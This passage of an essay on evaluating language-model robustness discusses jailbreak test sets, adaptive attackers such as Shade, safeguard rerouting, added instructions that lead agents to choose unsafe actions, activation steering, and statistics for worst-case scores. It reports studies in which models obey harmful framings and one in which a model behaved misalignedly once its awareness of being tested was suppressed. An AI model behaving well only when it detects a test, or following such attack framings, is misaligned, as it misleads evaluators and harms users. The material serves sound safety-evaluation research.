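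Fixed sets can also favor new models because of how testers build them. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each fails on 5% of all attack prompts, independently of the other. If a tester collects only prompts that beat the older model, the older model will score 0% on them and the newer one will score 95%. Real test sets are less extreme, but they have the same bias. OpenAI generated its fixed jailbreak prompts by having attacker models try to break earlier GPT models, and warns that it therefore expects the low scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic notes that models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the resulting attacks, and leaves those models out of its comparison.

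Training against an attacker causes a related problem, because the model may learn to resist that attacker in particular. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to find weaknesses in its models and to train them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that human red teaming could not keep up with the models, which had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. For the Astra card, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. This checks whether the resistance carries over to an unfamiliar attacker, though the prompts still don't change in response to Astra's answers.

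### Stronger and adaptive attackers

Like the image defenses, many defenses for language models have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defense. In *The attacker moves second* (2025), which Anthropic's cards cite, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

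For its adaptive tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan that learns from its interactions with models. The card for Opus 4.6 gives results for coding and for operating a computer through its graphical interface. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once, with extended thinking and without additional safeguards unless otherwise stated.

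| | Within 1 attempt | Within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Graphical interface, original attacker | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Graphical interface, stronger attacker | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Same, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker because the previous model, Opus 4.5, had already reached 0% against the original one. Against the original attacker, Opus 4.6 would have had a perfect score in both settings. Anthropic's later cards describe 14 graphical scenarios. If this test used the same 14, then 78.6% is 11 scenarios, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 95%, and the safeguards protected only three more scenarios.

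The zero for coding may also have depended on the attacker. The September card compares two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version had 200 attempts per scenario, and the models used extended thinking without probes.

| | Attempts, earlier attacker | Attempts, stronger attacker | Scenarios, earlier attacker | Scenarios, stronger attacker |
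|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 7 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 27 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 31 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 31 | 40 |

Opus 5 ranks second of four models per attempt against the earlier attacker but last against the stronger one. AutoAttack similarly changed the ranking of image classifiers.

The earlier version of Shade was only partly adaptive. Gray Swan trained it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new models. It was therefore adapted to the scenarios but not to the new models' weaknesses, which probably makes those models look somewhat safer than they are.

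In other ways these tests are harder on a model than real attacks would be. Anthropic describes the conditions as deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up the model, so they can't practice on it, and each further attempt increases the chance that someone notices. Success in all 40 scenarios shows that a well-prepared attacker can find these failures, but it doesn't mean that attackers outside the laboratory succeed nine times out of ten.

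### Budgets and safeguards

Testers measure attacker budgets in units that are hard to convert into one another. Shade gets 200 attempts per scenario. In another of Anthropic's tests, an attacking language model gets 400 calls to the target model and can return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever a filter blocks it. Trajectory Labs' budget was 74 hours of work. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests.

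Counting attempts also leaves out the attacker's preparation. Both versions of Shade had 200 attempts, but the second had more training, and its success rate on Opus 5 was 34 times as high. A budget in money can include the cost of preparation. In the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but their attacks did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

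Safeguards complicate comparisons further and can raise the measured success rate of attacks. In Anthropic's products, a filter that detects a possible cyberattack can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of blocking it. The September tests were the first to include this rerouting. In the tests with the earlier coding attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

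Against the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests and failed on roughly 89% of those. These failures account for all of the 56.87% score given to Fable 5.1 as a product. The newer model itself never failed on the 2,826 requests it answered, but the filter had let those through, so they may have been easier to resist, and this result doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have done on the rest.

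The results for Opus 5 also show the effect of rerouting. Anthropic reported in July that 0.56% of attempts by the earlier coding attacker succeeded, in 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, when Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests, the figures were 2.68% and 27 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5, whose requests weren't rerouted in either test, stayed at about 0.3% and seven scenarios. The attacker had therefore probably not changed, and most of the increase for Opus 5 came from rerouting.

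Even a minor setting can affect the result. Gray Swan found that runs labeled "without thinking" in the July tests had used thinking because the default setting had changed. For Opus 5 on the graphical interface, the reported rate was 0.39% of attempts. With the setting corrected, Anthropic reported 3.57%, although rerouting may also account for some of the increase.

In the published results, Opus 5 ranges from almost never failing to always failing. All the rates below count a scenario as a failure if at least one attack attempt succeeds.

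| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attempts | Scenarios that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks, July | 1 | 0.2% |
| Stored attacks, July | 15 | 2.0% |
| Larger set of stored attacks, September | 15 | 4.8% |
| Coding attacker, July | 200 | 32.5% |
| Same attacker with rerouting, September | 200 | 67.5% |
| Stronger coding attacker with rerouting, September | 200 | 100% |

The model is the same in every row, so scores of 2.0% for one company's model and 67.5% for another's would not show that the first is safer. Even the two results for 15 attempts come from different scenarios, attacks and filters around the model.

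## How should the neighborhood be chosen?

The results for Claude Opus 5 varied so much partly because each test allowed different attack prompts. Any worst-case score depends on which variants the tester includes, and a developer could raise its score by picking an easy set. A good neighborhood passes four tests:

- Same behavior: if the model should refuse the seed prompt, it should refuse every variant too.
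- Reach: a real user or attacker could produce the variants.
- Coverage: the set includes the failures that the tester is worried about.
- Search: testers can find the failures in the set or prove a limit on them.

If the right behavior differs between variants of a prompt, a model can lose credit for a correct answer. If the neighborhood includes variants that nobody could produce, the model can fail on inputs it will never receive. A neighborhood that leaves out the failures of concern gives false reassurance, and one that testers can't search well gives a score that is too high.

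The tests also conflict, because a larger neighborhood covers more failures but is harder to search and more likely to contain a variant that requires different behavior. The table lists rough verdicts on eight kinds of neighborhood.

| Neighborhood | Same behavior | Reach | Coverage | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ball around a picture | Usually | Yes, but attackers rarely need it | Narrow | Search and some proofs |
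| Character edits | Usually, if few | Anyone | Narrow | Search and some proofs |
| Synonyms | Depends on context | Anyone | Narrow | Search and some proofs |
| Paraphrases | After checking | Anyone | Ordinary users | Search only |
| Embedding distance | Unclear | Only where a prompt exists | Unclear | Search only |
| Added framing | If the request stays intact | Anyone | Many jailbreaks | Search only |
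| System prompt or history | Depends on the change | Operators, some attackers | Agents' failures | Search only |
| Internal activations | Unclear for large changes | Whoever runs the model | Hidden weaknesses | Easy search, hard proofs |

### Small changes to pictures

Image researchers usually test the ball of slightly altered pictures around each original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that this set rarely matches what attackers can do. They found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a recording filmed off a television. Spammers need to deliver an advertisement and malware authors need a working program, but both can write everything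 from scratch. A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera.

Many papers use the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works on every car. The ball is also a poor model of what people notice, because shifting a picture by one pixel hardly changes how it looks but usually moves it far outside the ball.

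The ball is still useful as a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make any change that preserves a picture's content can also make the small changes inside the ball, so a network that fails there fails against this attacker too. The score in the ball is therefore an upper bound on the score against the attacker. Researchers still use such balls for language models that accept pictures, as in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

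How loose is this upper bound? Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks to resist particular attacks on photographs in 100 categories. They then measured how well resistance to the usual attacks carried over to six others, including artificial fog, artificial snow and warping. They tested each attack at six sizes and calculated

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training at those sizes)

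The denominator uses networks trained against that same attack, so a network that scores 100 does as well as if it had been trained against the attack. The table's last column averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks. L-infinity radii are in brightness levels.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | L-infinity score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
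| L-infinity, radius 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, radius 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training in the L-infinity ball helps against unforeseen attacks up to a point. Raising the training radius from 4 to 16 increases the L-infinity score by 17 points but lowers the score on unforeseen attacks by almost five. A tester using only the L-infinity ball would prefer the network trained at radius 16 to the one trained with L2 distance, which does far better on unforeseen attacks. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, a later paper with eighteen new attacks, found many techniques that improve resistance to attacks outside the training set.

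### When the set is too large

A larger ball covers more attacks, but a ball that is too large also contains pictures with a different right answer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain gray picture with every pixel at 0.5 differs from any other picture by at most 0.5 per pixel. A network that gave each picture's correct label to everything within that radius would have to put the gray picture in every category at once.

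*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that the problem starts at smaller radii. The researchers changed each pixel value in images of handwritten digits by at most 0.4, trying to change which digit people saw. Forty people then labeled the altered images, and a change counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. An automated method succeeded on 37 of 100 digits. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand and succeeded on 88% of them.

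The researchers gave these pictures to a network with a certificate for the same radius. The network provably kept the correct answer on 87% of the original test digits under any change within that radius, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the network would keep its answer even where a person would change theirs. Adversarial training had a similar effect. On digits that people relabeled after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and an adversarially trained one never did.

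A distance measure would avoid this problem if it always put inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different right answers. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a measure, one labeled example per category would be enough to classify any new input, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

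The same argument applies to text. If a distance measure always put requests a model should refuse closer to each other than to any harmless request, it would itself be a perfect filter. Testers therefore can't rely on a formula to decide which variants belong in a neighborhood, and someone has to judge what the right behavior is.

### Edited, reworded and reframed prompts

A neighborhood of character edits covers typing errors, which users make often, and a few such errors rarely change what a prompt asks for. But it leaves out the many successful jailbreaks that rewrite the whole prompt.

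Whether two words are synonyms depends on context. For example, "murder" can often replace "kill", but not in a prompt about killing a running program. Errors also accumulate with each replacement. If each one keeps the meaning 98% of the time, independently of the others, a prompt with 20 replaced words keeps its meaning only 67% of the time. The proof methods for synonyms cover every combination of replacements on the list, including those that change the prompt's meaning.

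Paraphrases are closer to what ordinary users do, since different people word the same request differently, but testers have to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guard models, which judge whether a language model's answer is safe. They had a small language model paraphrase the answers and then discard any paraphrase that had changed the meaning. Among answers that the guard models confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that they rated safe. Some of those safe ratings may be correct, because the small model was checking its own paraphrases and may have missed changes in meaning.

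Even if mistakes of this kind are rare, a large neighborhood is likely to contain at least one. If each of ten variants independently has a 7% chance of losing its harmful intent, about the rate Zhou and colleagues found, 52% of neighborhoods will contain at least one variant that doesn't belong.

A list of paraphrases also doesn't represent an attacker, who can write any prompt. Someone who wants instructions for a cyberattack is in much the same position as the spammer described by Gilmer and colleagues, because the prompt can look like anything as long as the answer contains the instructions. This attacker's neighborhood is every prompt for which a full answer would supply the instructions, and the seed prompt is used only to specify the goal.

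Nobody can list that set, but a tester can cover more of it by adding framing to the request, such as a role for the model or a claimed purpose. With ten framings and up to three applied in sequence, each seed has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 variants, few enough to test all of them. But some framings change how the model should respond. It should explain how a scam works to a bank that wants to warn its customers, but it should not write a script for someone who wants to run the scam.

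### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. A tester could therefore define the neighborhood as all prompts whose embeddings lie within some distance of the seed prompt's.

Embedding distance helps predict how far safety training carries over. In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) trained three small open-weight models to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts, then sampled ten answers to each of 2,999 other jailbreak prompts. The last two columns of the table come from curves they fitted to the refusal rates after training.

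| | All prompts, before training | All prompts, after | Nearest to training prompts | Farthest from training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% | 26% |

Refusal falls steeply with distance, but lack of training may not be the only reason. After training, Llama refused the farthest prompts 22% of the time, below its average for all prompts before training, so those prompts were probably harder for it from the start. The result also depends on how the researchers computed the embeddings, and the table uses the method that gave the strongest effect. With embeddings taken from the prompt's last token, Llama's refusal rate fell only from 89% to 49%.

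If a model learns to refuse only near its training prompts, a developer can raise its score by training on prompts that resemble the benchmark, and testing a narrow neighborhood around the benchmark prompts won't show how the model handles more distant ones. Wang and colleagues describe this as a game in which a tester sends a new prompt each round and the developer trains on it, which protects every prompt within a distance ε of it.

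In the simplest example, the tester has five prompts evenly spaced around a circle of length 1. The developer can make new training prompts by shifting old ones by 1/3 of the circle. A shift of 1/3 falls short of the prompt at 2/5 by 1/15. If ε is below 1/15, shifting is useless, so the developer has to learn the five prompts one at a time and the tester finds failures for five rounds. If ε is slightly larger than 1/15, the tester finds failures for only three rounds.

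Embedding distance has serious drawbacks as a rule for choosing variants. A harmless prompt can lie close to a harmful one, and many points within the chosen distance don't correspond to any prompt. If testers use each model's own embeddings, as in this experiment, the same distance also covers different prompts for different models. Embedding distance is better suited to checking whether variants chosen another way are spread widely enough.

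### One added sentence

Variants can also change the context around a request. A model working as an agent reads a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the company that set it up, and a log of earlier actions. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which the log shows three harmful actions and the model must choose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. In one scenario, the log shows someone joining a chat for leaked exam questions, buying a set and studying from it. The options include telling the instructor and sharing answers with allies.

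He tested 17 models on each scenario with a neutral system prompt, and again after adding one sentence telling the model that its behavior must stay consistent with the strategy in the log. The table shows how often seven of the models chose an unsafe action.

| | Neutral system prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
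| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |

The sentence reverses the ranking of GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano, but only when combined with a harmful log. With the sentence and a log of only safe actions, no model chose an unsafe action more than 8% of the time. Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 failed often only with both the sentence and the harmful log, so a tester who started from a safe log and changed one thing at a time would miss nearly all of their failures.

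The sentence may not count as a perturbation. Unlike a typing error, it gives a model a reason to act differently, because it is an instruction, and after three harmful actions only the unsafe options comply with it. A model that chooses one of them has given too much weight to a relevant change, which is a different fault from changing its choice because of irrelevant wording.

The instruction to be consistent mostly leaves the right behavior unchanged, though, and that is what matters for a safety score. In another scenario, a graduate student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and an advisor asks for the raw data. The instruction doesn't make it acceptable to backdate a document so that the exclusions look planned, yet nine of the 17 models chose to do so. It therefore belongs in the neighborhood, provided that the tester reports the result as obedience to a bad instruction,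 not as sensitivity to wording. The tester should leave out a sentence saying that the model is writing a villain's next move in a novel, because that would change the right behavior.

The sentence also passes the test of reach, at least for operators, who might innocently write it to stop an agent from changing course halfway through a task. Ordinary users usually can't edit the system prompt. An attacker might be able to plant false entries in the log, but Rodríguez Salgado didn't test whether models obey the same sentence when it appears in an email or on a web page.

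The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Rodríguez Salgado wrote the options and decided which were unsafe. He ran each scenario once per condition, asked the models only to name an action, and turned off extended reasoning where he could. When a second experiment repeated the combination of three harmful actions and the added sentence, Opus 4.7 chose an unsafe action about 70% of the time instead of 91%. He attributes this to a more gradual response to harmful history, but that doesn't explain why two apparently identical conditions gave different results.

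### Changes inside the model

Testers can also alter the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, instead of the prompt. Activations vary continuously, as pixel values do, so testers can use the gradient methods developed for images. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* that such changes can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. After training meant to make the model more robust, a different layer became the most vulnerable, so testing the same layer before and after training could overstate the improvement.

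The size of the neighborhood also matters. In an earlier version of the work, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), roughly twice as many requests failed when changes to any single layer counted as when only changes to the most vulnerable layer did. The researchers call the changes minor, but they scale the added numbers to have the same average and spread as the activations, so each change, as a vector, is as long as the activation it alters. This is very different from moving a pixel value by 3% of its range.

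Users can't change a model's activations directly, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that they almost certainly can't reproduce such changes exactly by writing a prompt. There are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering adds a vector to the activations, and under the proof's assumptions the chance that the result lands exactly on another of these points is zero. The researchers also searched three models for prompts that reproduce steered activations and found none.

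They rightly conclude that a failure under steering doesn't establish a vulnerability to prompts, but their proof doesn't rule one out either. It covers only exact matches between steered activations and those a prompt can produce, and it sets no minimum distance between the two. A jailbreak can also produce the same unsafe answer from quite different activations.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can steer it, and some do so for innocent reasons. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward "self-awareness" raised its attack success rate on harmful requests from 4% to 42%. An operator who steers a model should therefore test the steered version.

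Steering can also help testers check whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Mishra and colleagues recount that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in Anthropic's standard tests, but showed misaligned behavior 8% of the time in one trial where Anthropic used steering to suppress its awareness of being tested. Although no user can produce the steered activations directly, they could represent ordinary use better than the unaltered ones, because real requests may lack the signs of a test.

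### Harmless requests next to harmful ones

Any harmful request can be turned into a harmless one by editing one word at a time. At some step the right behavior switches from refusing to answering, so two texts one word apart must call for opposite behavior, as with "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a bath bomb?" The first question has six words, so a neighborhood of six word edits around it contains every possible prompt of up to six words. A model certified to refuse everything in that neighborhood would be useless for questions that short.

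A safety score alone would reward this kind of refusal. Pinneri and Louizos found a similar problem when they trained guard models to rate all paraphrases of an answer alike. One training method made ratings more consistent partly by pushing them all toward "safe", and accuracy fell.

Testers therefore need a worst-case score for harmless requests too. Let S be the share of harmful seeds on which the model refuses every variant, and H the share of harmless seeds on which it answers every variant. If each harmful seed has a harmless partner on the same topic, as in JailbreakBench, a tester can also calculate P, the share of pairs in which the model behaves correctly on both neighborhoods. P lies between

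S + H − 1 and the smaller of S and H

(or between zero and the smaller of the two if S + H is below 1). For example, if S = 90% and H = 80%, P is between 70% and 80%. Refusing everything and answering everything both give P = 0%.

The harmless seeds need the same kinds of variants as the harmful ones and an equally thorough search. ParaGuard's paraphrases are a start, but most checks are much smaller. Wang and colleagues tried only 30 harmless prompts on each of their retrained models and saw at most one refusal per model. One refusal in 30 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 17%. Testers can also reuse paraphrases of harmful prompts that lost their harmful intent, since these are harmless requests close to the boundary. If people disagree about whether a variant is harmful, the tester can leave it out of both sets.

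### Reporting several nested neighborhoods

A tester who can't decide how large the neighborhood should be could report worst-case scores for several neighborhoods, each containing the previous one. The true worst-case score can only stay the same or fall as the neighborhood grows, so the results form a curve that shows how large a change has to be before the model fails.

Such curves can reveal differences that testing a single size would miss. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) compares versions of LLaVA, a language model that accepts pictures. Undefended versions failed against targeted attacks at radii of 4/255 and 16/255, while two versions with earlier defenses withstood attacks at the smaller radius but not the larger. Testing only one radius would have made those defenses look either sufficient or almost worthless. Kang and colleagues similarly found that a network trained against L2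 changes seemed to resist warping until they tested stronger warping.

In the added-sentence study, the number of harmful actions in the log plays the same role. With one harmful action in the log, Sonnet 4.6 chose an unsafe action 44% of the time and GPT-5.5 at most 3%. With two, the rates were 98% and 76%. With all three, the models did about equally badly.

Scores on nested sets can mislead because testers search large sets less thoroughly than small ones. Suppose a seed has 25 wordings, one of which always fails, and the tester tries them all. The tester then moves to a set of 1,000 wordings that contains the same 25 and no other failures, but tries only 25 at random. There is a 97.5% chance of missing the bad wording, so the model will probably look safer on the larger set, even though adding wordings can't improve the true worst-case score. To prevent this, testers should count every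 failure found in a smaller set as a failure in the larger ones.

The larger sets are also more likely to contain variants that call for different behavior. Kang and colleagues strengthened their attacks until adversarially trained networks performed poorly or the images began to confuse people. Once the images confuse people, a falling score may no longer reflect a fault in the network.

Nesting also works only when the changes have a natural order. Two typing errors are a larger change than one, but a translation and a role-playing frame can't be ranked by size. Suppose model A fails on 30% of seeds after translation and never after framing, while model B does the reverse. If the tester starts with paraphrases, which both models pass, and adds translations before framings, A looks worse at the second step. If the tester adds framings first, B looks worse at that step. Both models end with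 a worst-case score of 70% in either order.

Testers can avoid choosing an order by reporting a separate curve for each kind of change. They also need to keep the results for each seed, because if the scores are 70% after translation and 70% after framing, the combined score could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

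## Which statistics lie between the average and the worst case?

A single variant can determine a worst-case score while barely changing the average, so researchers have proposed several statistics between the two. Some ignore a small share of the variants or give extra weight to the worst ones. Others use a small test to forecast the worst result in a much larger test.

### Why a maximum is hard to estimate

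A tester can estimate the average failure probability from a random sample of variants, and the precision depends on the sample size, however large the neighborhood is. The highest failure probability in the sample is a much worse estimate of the true maximum. It tends to rise as the tester tries more variants, and it stays too low until the sample includes the worst one. Suppose one variant in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do. A random sample of 100 variants has a 99% chance of missing the one that fails, and the tester will then estimate both the average and the maximum at 0%, when they are actually 0.01% and 100%.

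In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues drew 500 random pictures from the ball around each CIFAR-10 test picture. For a network with ordinary training, the average loss was 0.45, and the highest loss in each sample averaged about 1.2. PGD, the gradient search, reached an average of 18.1 in the same ball. They also tested flips, rotations, crops and changes of scale, a neighborhood that only a few numbers describe. The highest loss in 500 random tries there averaged about 3.9, compared with 5.6 for a search that favored high losses. By the same logic, random sampling should come much closer to the worst case for a few dozen paraphrases of a prompt than for all the strings of characters that an attacker could add to it.

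### Summarizing one neighborhood

Take a seed prompt with ten variants whose failure probabilities are 0%, 0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 80%. Their mean is 10%. Compare this uneven seed with an even one, whose ten variants each fail 10% of the time. Besides the mean and the maximum, a tester could calculate:

- The failing share, which is the share of variants whose failure probability s is above a chosen threshold, such as 5%.
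- The quantile at tolerance ρ, which is the lowest value that at most a share ρ of the variants exceed. With ρ = 10%, this is the 90th percentile.
- The tail average, which is the mean of s over the worst share ρ of the variants. Investors use it under the name conditional value at risk.
- The q-norm, (mean of s^q)^(1/q). At q = 1 it equals the mean, and it approaches the maximum as q grows.

| | Uneven seed | Even seed |
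|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 10% |
| Failing share, threshold 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 90th percentile | 10% | 10% |
| q-norm, q = 2 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Tail average, worst 20% | 45% | 10% |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 63.5% | 10% |
| Maximum | 80% | 10% |

The 90th percentile is the same for both seeds because it is not affected by the variant that fails 80% of the time. The failing share even makes the uneven seed look safer. The tail average and the q-norm both reflect the bad variant.

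The tail average is never below the quantile at the same tolerance, so it can serve as a cautious substitute. It is also easier to use in training, because it equals the minimum over c of

c + [mean of max(s − c, 0)] / ρ

For the uneven seed with ρ = 20%, the minimum occurs at c = 10%, where the formula gives 10% + 7%/0.2 = 45%. This form suits gradient methods, which adjust c and the network's weights together.

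Rice and colleagues prefer the q-norm because, they argue, the maximum can give too much weight to regions that make up almost none of the neighborhood, and the mean can give too little to small regions that still matter. But random sampling underestimates the q-norm too when q is large. So they start with random points in the ball, gradually shift toward points with higher losses, and take the geometric mean of all the losses along the way. At q = 1,000, this gave an estimate of 4.99 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1.22 from plain random sampling.

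Even the higher figure is far below the 18.1 that PGD reached. This gap can arise without any error, because in 3,072 dimensions a region with high losses can fill an extremely small share of the ball. If a share of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the ball had a loss of 18 and the rest had none, the q-norm at q = 1,000 would be only 5.7. The guarantee that a q-norm provides is hard to state in plain words. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* and propose a measure that is easier to interpret.

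### Tolerating a small share of failures

Probabilistic robustness counts a picture as correct at tolerance ρ if the network misclassifies at most a share ρ of the ball around it. For prompts, the corresponding score is the fraction of seeds for which at most a share ρ of the variants fail. With a finite list of variants and ρ = 0, this is the worst-case score.

The choice of tolerance ρ can decide which model ranks first. In the earlier example, Model A failed on all 25 wordings of four seeds in 100, so it scores 96% at any ρ below 100%. Model B failed on one of the 25 wordings of every seed, so it scores 0% if ρ is below 4% and 100% if ρ is 4% or more.

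Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to minimize the tail average of the loss. The table compares this network with two others at the usual radius of 8/255.

| Training | Original pictures | Correct on at least 99% of the ball | Correct under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

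The probabilistic network keeps nearly all of its ordinary accuracy and has the best score in the middle column, but PGD still finds an error near almost every picture. The effects of random changes to thousands of pixel values mostly cancel out, so a network can classify 99% of the points in the ball correctly and still have no resistance to a directed search for errors.

The same effect explains why this kind of robustness reduces accuracy so little. Robey and colleagues studied a simple problem in which a classifier separates two overlapping clouds of points with a straight boundary. The gap between the best robust and the best ordinary performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, for any fixed tolerance above zero but not for zero tolerance.

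Probabilistic robustness is therefore a better measure of safety for a user whose wording varies at random than for an attacker who looks for the remaining 1%. It also takes far fewer tests to check than a maximum does. Kaur calculates that 299 random variants without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of variants fail. But for the 20-word prompt with 95 trillion variants, that could still mean nearly 950 billion failures.

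A tester also has to decide how often to draw each variant, and text has no obvious equivalent of sampling uniformly from a ball. Adding safe variants to a neighborhood doesn't change the maximum, but it can improve every other statistic in the table. If a tester adds five wordings on which Model B is safe, B's failing share drops from 4% to 3.3%. At a tolerance of 3.5%, that raises B's score from 0% to 100%, although the model is the same and still fails on the same wordings.

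Liu, Li and colleagues set a failure rate and look for the smallest shift in wording and topics that produces it, in *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger set

A developer may test 1,000 prompts before release and then receive millions. Even if the test prompts are typical, the worst of the later prompts will probably be worse than anything in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse by extending the trend among the highest elicitation probabilities:

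1. Estimate the elicitation probability s for each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log s), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The highest marks the top 1/m of prompts, the second highest the top 2/m, and so on. Fit a straight line to these points: log(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the top 1/n of prompts, where n is the number expected after release. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and s = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the score back to a probability.

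(The paper prints the formula in step 4 with −b in place of +b, which doesn't follow from the line in step 3.)

The transform stretches probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, so the forecast can't exceed 100%. For example, 0.01%, 1% and 50% have scores of about −2.2, −1.5 and 0.4. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of results above a given value falls along a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have this shape and call their approach the Gumbel-tail method.

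Suppose the highest of 1,000 elicitation probabilities is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%, and that, for simplicity, the line is drawn through these two points only. Between the top 1% of prompts and the top 0.1%, −log s falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight, −log s falls by a third again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast for the worst prompt is therefore 4.6% among 10,000 prompts, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million.

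To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They put the questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. In most tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes far less compute than sampling many answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

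The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This advantage is important because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

Some forecasts were far off, however. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Even these errors were small in absolute terms, because the probability of any one exact sentence is tiny.

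Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions per substance. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any question would get harmful instructions in more than half of its answers.

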